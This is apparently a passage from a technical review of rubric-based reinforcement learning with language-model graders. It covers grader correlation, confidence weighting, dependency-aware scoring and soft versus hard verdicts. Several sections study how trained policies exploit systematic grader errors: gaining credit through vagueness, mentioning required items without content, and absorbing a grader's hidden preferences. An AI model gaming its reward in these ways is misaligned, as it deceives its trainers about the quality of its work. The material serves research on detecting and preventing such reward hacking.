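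Graders from different developers lie in between. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, judge whether one sentence follows from another. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine graders were worth 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, two graders are worth 1.4, and no number of graders can be worth more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, and the best single model roughly matched or beat the majority vote. Asking the graders to reason first raised the correlation to 0.46.

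More accurate graders are not necessarily more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the better response about 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent graders. Errors by leading models and small open models had a correlation of just 0.07, and adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of independent graders from 1.9 to 3.8. This added independence did not make up for the small models' weaker grading. The majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

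Adding graders does not remove errors they all share, and these errors matter more in training, where a policy can learn to exploit them. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that averaging several reward models reduced this exploitation but did not end it, because all the models had similar error patterns. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, proved that a larger ensemble brings the policy closer to one trained on the true reward if the errors average to zero.

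Disagreement still helps identify likely mistakes. When all nine of Kohli's graders agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, but when at least one disagreed, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. Dropping disputed items would remove most of the mistakes, but not those that all nine graders made.

### Does dropping discard the hardest cases?

At its best thresholds, RaRE dropped about 5% of medical responses with Gemini and DeepSeek, and 24% of science responses with DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini. The policy may need these responses to improve. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) found that GRPO gains most from problems that the untrained model rarely solves.

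However, a problem that is hard to solve may be easy to grade. Anyone with the answer key can reject a wrong answer to a difficult calculation. The bone marrow response was not hard to grade either, since it contradicted an explicit rubric item. In another example, a response correctly named the hormone motilin but left out a term the rubric required. Its ratings were 4.00 and 2.63 because the graders differed in how strictly they applied a clear criterion.

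According to the survey *Checking the Checkers*, graders wrongly reject correct responses mostly on hard problems, so dropping responses on which graders disagree may withhold credit for rare successes. But the survey also reports that these responses are mostly incorrect, so dropping them lets many bad responses go unpenalized. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested harsher rules, such as using the lowest score in the ensemble. Using the lowest score would give the bone marrow response a reward of 0.39 and an advantage of −1.04 in the group above, so training would discourage it. The same rule would penalize a good response whenever the stricter grader was wrong.

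*PADMÉ* (2026) offers some evidence against the objection. It used two graders to filter pairs of responses, and human annotators did not feel significantly more confident about the pairs the graders kept than about the pairs they removed. However, these pairs were for evaluation, and the annotators' confidence is only a rough measure of difficulty.

Keeping disputed responses would help only if someone could score them correctly. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), no single grader reliably matched the human decision on disputed citations. Liu and colleagues tried to reuse dropped responses later in training, scoring them by how much the policy's probability of writing them had changed. With Gemini and DeepSeek, this lowered the score from 0.295 to between 0.248 and 0.284. The method added no new judgment of quality, so the failure doesn't show that the responses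 were worthless. A better test would be to have people label a few hundred dropped responses and to count how many came from prompts the policy rarely answers well.

*RAR²* discards less because it removes only the unstable criterion and still compares the responses on the others. RaRE can't do this, since each of its graders gives one rating for the whole rubric.

### Confidence weights for single criteria

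In *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) weight each criterion separately. One grader at temperature 0 judges the criterion under six paraphrased prompts. They take the majority as a hard verdict and set the criterion's weight by how the six verdicts split.

The weights come from the distances between the vote fraction and the correct verdict on about 2,000 labeled criteria. A new verdict's weight is roughly the share of these distances that are at least as large as the distance between its own vote fraction and the majority verdict. A unanimous verdict has a distance of 0, so its weight is 1. A 4–2 verdict has a distance of 0.33, so if 15% of the labeled criteria have a distance at least that large, its weight is about 0.15.

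The table shows the results of training two policies with GRPO, as Arena-Hard win rates and GPQA Diamond accuracy in percent.

| Criterion weights | Qwen3-8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen3-8B, GPQA | GLM-4-9B, Arena-Hard | GLM-4-9B, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 61.9 | 55.1 | 30.0 | 33.3 |
| From repeated samples | 67.8 | 58.6 | 38.4 | 38.9 |
| From paraphrases, without labels | 67.3 | 58.1 | 39.0 | 35.4 |
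| From paraphrases, with labels | 76.5 | 65.7 | 48.7 | 50.0 |

Without labels, paraphrases did no better than repeated samples, so most of the gain seems to come from using the labels to set the weights. The gains are large, but the paper does not report repeated training runs.

The method may also reward vagueness, because the weights depend on the response. Suppose two responses clearly meet the first of two criteria and fail the second, but the vote on the second is unanimous for one response and 4–2 for the other. The first response scores 1/2, or 0.50. The second scores 1/1.15, or 0.87, because the split vote gives its failure little weight. Averaging the vote fractions would give it 0.67. A policy could therefore raise its reward by making its failures harder to recognize.

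Pan and colleagues prove that, for any value α, the chance that a verdict is correct but gets a weight of α or less is at most α. The proof assumes that new verdicts resemble the labeled ones, which becomes less likely as the policy changes. The guarantee also covers only correct verdicts. If the grader makes the same mistake under all six wordings, the wrong verdict gets the full weight of 1.

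## Systematic grader errors under soft aggregation

Confidence weighting and repeated voting do not correct a mistake that the grader makes confidently under every wording of the prompt. The damage depends on whether training can push the policy toward responses that trigger the mistake.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) measured how often graders make such mistakes and what happens when a policy trains on them. The reference was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The table compares hard verdicts with the panel's majority on responses by the untrained policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts. The figures are percentages of all criteria.

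| Grader | Medical, wrongly passed | Medical, wrongly failed | Science, wrongly passed | Science, wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.0 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3 | 6.8 | 19.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1 | 1.0 | 31.0 | 1.5 |

The error rate among unmet criteria is higher than these figures. If 70% of the criteria are unmet, GPT-4o-mini passes about 15% of the unmet medical criteria and 28% of the unmet science ones, and fails 23% and 15% of the met ones, respectively. In the earlier formula for a grader with fixed error rates, b is then about 0.6 in both domains, well above zero, so the policy should keep improving.

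When GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, the reward kept rising, but the panel's score leveled off and then began to fall. The medical policy's HealthBench score peaked at 0.293 after 200 updates and fell to 0.277 by update 450. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, the score reached 0.319 and stayed near that level.

Every 25 updates, Mahmoud and colleagues also measured the share of criteria the training grader had just started to pass that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts and from 63% to 75% on science prompts. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Each combination of grader and domain had only one training run, but policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed about the same rise on medical prompts.

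The formula failed because it assumes that error rates stay fixed, but training favors the responses that the grader overrates. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports a similar result for tasks with checkable answers. If a checker consistently misjudges outputs with a certain property, training may slow, stop improving or collapse, and the overall error rate does not reveal which. The survey *Checking the Checkers* concludes that the harm depends less on how often a grader errs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce the error.

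A test on fixed responses can therefore make a risky grader look acceptable. On responses labeled by medical and science experts, the panel members had a macro-F1 of 79 to 81 (out of 100), GPT-OSS-120B had about 80, and GPT-4o-mini had 76 and 75. A grader whose policy lost some of its gains scored only a few points below one whose policy kept them.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by cause. In 36%, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some of them. In 35%, the grader treated something as stated when the response only implied it or left it out. In the other 29%, the grader accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of the specific claim. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the split among the three causes was nearly the same. A soft verdict might help with criteria that have several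 parts, since finding only one of two parts is some reason to lower the probability, but it can't help where the grader doesn't detect that anything is missing.

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a warning sign that doesn't require a second grader. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled responses, and measured how much less probable those responses were without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria without being shown them. In all four main runs, the gap reached its minimum within 100 updates of the panel's highest score, while the training reward peaked at or near the end of every run.

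### Credit for missing content

In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) tested whether a grader's pass verdict depends on the content the criterion asks for. They had GPT-5.5 make two separate edits to each of 1,000 responses that had passed a criterion during training. One edit deleted everything the criterion requires but kept the general statements, and the other did the reverse.

| Grader | Still passes without the required content | Still passes without the general statements |
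|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

GPT-5.5 may have left traces of the required content in some responses, but this would explain these figures only if it had done so in most of them. In one of the paper's examples, a heart patient asks how often to have checkups and whether the schedule varies by region. The criterion requires the response to ask where the patient lives. The response only mentions that guidelines differ between regions, yet the grader passes it.

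In Fan and Yoon's remedy, the grader gives each criterion three soft scores between 0 and 1, for whether the response satisfies the requirement, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. The lowest score becomes the verdict, so scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.4 give 0.1. But all three scores come from the same grader in the same call, and a grader that hallucinates an action may also hallucinate the evidence for it.

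The full method also rewrites unclear criteria, adjusts their weights and adds a reward for answering factual questions. When Fan and Yoon removed the evidence checks and kept the soft satisfaction score, accuracy fell by 1.2 points on HealthBench-Hard, the hardest questions in HealthBench, and the score on a dental X-ray benchmark fell by 2.6. Each figure comes from one training run. For the 4-billion-parameter policy, switching from GRPO to Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the group's standard deviation, helped about as much on HealthBench-Hard as the whole method. The policy scored 10.6 with GRPO and an ordinary grader, 13.0 with the full method, and 13.3 with Dr. GRPO and the ordinary grader.

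### Criteria that depend on other criteria

Even if every verdict is reasonable by itself, the sum can be wrong. Suppose a patient with leg cramps has a potassium level of 3.9 mmol/L, which is normal. One criterion requires the response to explain that the level is normal, and another requires it to conclude that low potassium is probably not the main cause of the cramps. A response that misreads the result but reaches the right conclusion still earns credit for the conclusion, even though it lacks the correct reading that would support it.

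Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this false credit propagation in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*. It also affects penalties. For example, a penalty for recommending a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy should apply only if the patient is pregnant.

The GEAR method treats the grader's score on each criterion as the probability that the criterion holds. Before training, a language model reads the question and the rubric and links each "parent" criterion to the "child" criteria that depend on it. Each link has a retention factor λ, the share of the child's score that remains if the parent fails. λ is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 if the parent determines whether the child applies. People checked 180 links and judged 92% of them valid.

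If the parent holds, the child holds with probability p, the grader's score for it. If the parent fails, that probability drops to λp. Averaging over the two cases gives

adjusted child score = p × [q + (1 − q) × λ]

where q is the parent's own adjusted score, which is simply the grader's score if the parent depends on nothing else. A child with several parents has one bracket for each, multiplied together. The reward is the weighted sum of the adjusted scores divided by the total positive weight.

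In the potassium example, the normal test result is a strong prerequisite for the conclusion. If the grader gives the test result 0.10 and the conclusion 0.90, the adjusted score for the conclusion is 0.90 × (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.2) = 0.25. With equal weights, the reward is (0.10 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.18. The table compares GEAR with a flat sum and with a hard gate that sets the child's score to zero when the parent scores below 0.5.

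| Score for test result | Score for conclusion | Flat sum | Hard gate | GEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.18 |

The flat sum still gives 0.50 credit when the response almost certainly misreads the test. The hard gate removes that credit, but a small drop in the parent's score, from 0.55 to 0.45, reduces the reward by 0.50, compared with 0.09 under GEAR.

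GEAR also makes the reward more sensitive to grader errors on the parent. If the grader wrongly gives the misread test result 0.80 instead of 0.10, the flat reward rises by 0.35 and the GEAR reward by 0.60, because the error also restores most of the credit for the conclusion. A systematic error would distort the reward most on a criterion with many children.

### Results with GEAR

Lv and colleagues trained two policies with GRPO, changing only how they combined the scores. The table gives average scores on a writing benchmark, a legal benchmark and HealthBench over three training runs.

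| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Flat sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gate | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Flat sum, with dependencies written into the criteria | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

The three runs of each method differed little, with standard deviations of 0.4 to 0.7 for the flat sum, the gate and GEAR. GEAR also beat the flat sum under other graders, and human judges preferred the GEAR policy's response in 73% of the pairs where they had a preference. The Qwen policy scored 65.6 when the links were randomly rearranged, so the gain depends on having the right dependencies. Writing those dependencies into the criteria gave about half of the gain without a new formula.

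All of these methods, including the flat sum, started from the same soft scores, so GEAR's lead over the flat sum is not evidence that soft verdicts are better than hard ones. The comparison with the hard gate is closer to a test of that, but the gate both replaces the parent's probability with a yes or no and removes the child's whole score even when the prerequisite is weak.

Another run helps separate these effects. Lv and colleagues raised every λ to the fourth power, which lowers 0.6 to 0.13 and 0.2 to 0.002. A failed parent then removes almost everything, as with the gate, but its probability still counts. This version scored 68.0 with the Qwen policy, so about half of GEAR's 8.6-point lead over the gate seems to come from using probabilities and half from milder suppression.

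To measure false credit directly, Lv and colleagues had people label 300 cases. When the parent had failed, the child still contributed 0.082 of the maximum reward with the flat sum and 0.010 with GEAR. When the dependency held, GEAR kept 65% of the child's score and the hard gate kept 23%. A larger automatic test put false credit at 0.092 with the flat sum and 0.003 with GEAR, but it used the grader's scores to decide which parents had failed, so it missed any parent that the grader had wrongly passed.

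### Why multiplying probabilities can go wrong

GEAR's formula assumes that the grader's doubt about the child is independent of its doubt about the parent, but both doubts often have the same source. Suppose one ambiguous sentence determines both potassium criteria, so that either both hold, with probability 0.6, or both fail. The probability that both hold is then 0.6, but GEAR gives the child 0.6 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.41, because it discounts the child for doubt that the child's own score already includes. The error is small when the grader is nearly certain. If both probabilities are 0.95, for example, the adjusted score is 0.91.

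Multiplying two soft verdicts gives the chance of meeting both criteria only if the criteria are independent. For two verdicts of 0.6, the true chance can be anywhere from 0.2, when the criteria overlap as little as possible, to 0.6, when they always agree. Fan and Yoon's rule of taking the lowest score gives the top of that range. Asking the grader whether the response meets both criteria avoids assuming independence, but the grader can then make the compound mistake that Mahmoud and colleagues often found.

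The same problem arises when a child has several parents, as 30% of the dependent criteria do. If two strong prerequisites each hold with probability 0.5 and are independent, the child keeps 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of its score on average. If they always hold or fail together, the child keeps its full score half the time and 0.04 of it the other half, or 0.52 on average.

Lv and colleagues checked their shortcut against an exact calculation, and on HealthBench the rewards differed by only 0.004 on average. Both calculations treat criteria without parents as independent, so the check does not cover correlated grader mistakes. The grader judged up to four criteria per call, which may strengthen these correlations. The scores are only loosely probabilities. On HealthBench the grader stated a probability for each criterion, but on the writing and legal benchmarks it gave ratings or partial credit, which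 the code rescaled to between 0 and 1.

### Does partial credit limit errors or invite them?

The case for soft verdicts is clearest in a single group. Suppose three responses have rewards of 0.70, 0.50 and 0.40, and a fourth, V, deserves 0.35 because it omits a required action worth 0.25. The table shows how the verdict on that action affects V and the response with a reward of 0.50.

| Verdict on V's missing action | V's reward | V's advantage | Advantage of the 0.50 response |
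|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (correct) | 0.35 | −1.03 | +0.09 |
| 1 (hard mistake) | 0.60 | +0.45 | −0.45 |
| 0.60 (unsure) | 0.50 | −0.23 | −0.23 |
| 0.95 (confident) | 0.59 | +0.37 | −0.42 |

The mistaken hard verdict reverses the sign of both advantages. A soft verdict of 0.60 keeps V's advantage negative, but one of 0.95 barely helps. Soft verdicts therefore protect the policy only if the grader assigns lower probabilities to its wrong verdicts, but Qi, Dantsev and Sun found that wrong verdicts often have token probabilities as high as correct ones. Fan and Yoon's deletion test could settle the question for rubric criteria, but it recorded only passes and fails, not probabilities. If the probability of a pass dropped sharply when the required content was deleted, a soft reward would remove much of the false credit.

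The argument against soft verdicts is that small amounts of undeserved credit add up. Suppose a rubric has ten equal criteria. One response clearly meets three of them, scoring 0.95 on each, and scores 0.05 on the rest. Another vaguely touches on all ten and scores 0.40 on each. The vague response gets the higher soft reward, 0.40 against 0.32, whereas thresholding the verdicts at 0.5 would give it 0 and the other response 0.30. If the grader is calibrated, responses like the vague one meet four criteria on average and deserve the higher reward. If the grader overrates vagueness, the policy can raise its reward by adding more hints without ever meeting a criterion.

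A threshold removes that slope below 0.5, but it also erases real differences between responses on the same side of the cutoff. Sampled hard verdicts keep the slope, because their average is the soft verdict.

A rubric can create this kind of slope even when every verdict is hard. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) edited an untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the standard weighted-sum reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. After training on that reward, the policy scored higher on HealthBench's detailed criteria (32.1, up from 26.6) but lower on separate physician-written criteria about whether the response suited the patient (26.0, down from 54.1).

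Mahmoud and colleagues found a related problem even with their stronger grader. The panel preferred the trained medical policy on 86% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78% when it didn't. About 90% of the rubric weight was for including something and only 9% was for avoiding a fault. A more accurate grader, with hard or soft verdicts, still wouldn't penalize faults that the rubric leaves out.

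*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also comes closest to a matched test of partial credit. The researchers combined each prompt's criteria into two to five broader requirements. In one version, a response earned credit for a requirement only if it met every criterion in it. In another, the grader could give four levels of credit. Averaged over three runs, the policies scored 36.8 and 36.3 on the physician-written criteria, a difference well within the variation between runs. Partial credit did no visible harm there, but the four levels measured how fully a response met a requirement rather than how sure the grader was. When all the criteria were merged into one all-or-nothing requirement, rewards were identical within about two thirds of the groups of responses.

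*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence against partial credit. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to make fewer false claims, using as the reward either the share of claims that were correct or a 1 given only if a check found no errors. The all-or-nothing policy had a lower rate of false claims in long answers (45.8% against 51.7%). Its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell by 1.4%, compared with 22.8% for the partial-credit policy. Chen and colleagues argue that partial credit lets the policy raise its reward by changing its style. But the partial-credit check extracted claims and verified each separately, while the all-or-nothing check compared the whole response with the retrieved documents at once, so the result can't be attributed to partial credit alone.

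GEAR's lead over the hard gate and *SERPO*'s gain on HealthBench from soft verdicts both suggest the opposite, but neither experiment tracked how many unmet criteria earned credit as the policy changed. No study discussed here trains one policy on a grader's probabilities and another on the same probabilities thresholded at 0.5, then uses a stronger grader to compare how much false credit the two policies receive.

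Systematic grader errors are not difficult to measure. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the policy's responses every 20 updates with both the training grader and a stronger grader from another model family, and counts the criteria that only the training grader passes. For a soft reward, one would instead add up the probabilities that the training grader gives to criteria the stronger grader rejects, because counting passes would miss the many small amounts of credit that worry critics of soft verdicts.

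### Hidden preferences in fine-grained scores

Detailed scores can also pass on preferences unrelated to the task. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained two small models, with 1 and 1.7 billion parameters, to write lists of invented words or numbers. The grader was a copy of the same model, prompted or fine-tuned to love a particular animal. The reward was the list's log-likelihood, the log of the probability the grader assigned to it, rather than a verdict on any rubric criterion.

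GRPO still moved the policy's preference toward the grader's preferred animal, relative to a run whose grader preferred a different one. Kim and Choi detected this in 17 of 48 experimental settings, at a 5% false discovery rate. The effects were small, typically changing the relative probability of the two animal names by a few percent. In two settings, they removed only the part of the reward that differed between the two graders, and the transfer disappeared. They also tested graders that preferred rude or harsh answers, and some policies shifted slightly toward describing themselves as rude or harsh.

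Replacing the scores with ranks did not noticeably weaken the transfer in the two settings tested, so the order of the responses was enough to transfer the preference. Hard verdicts that leave many responses tied would give less information about that order. But Kim and Choi did not test rubric rewards, and a yes-or-no judgment about a stated requirement is very different from the likelihood of a whole text. They also detected no transfer when the grader came from a different model family.
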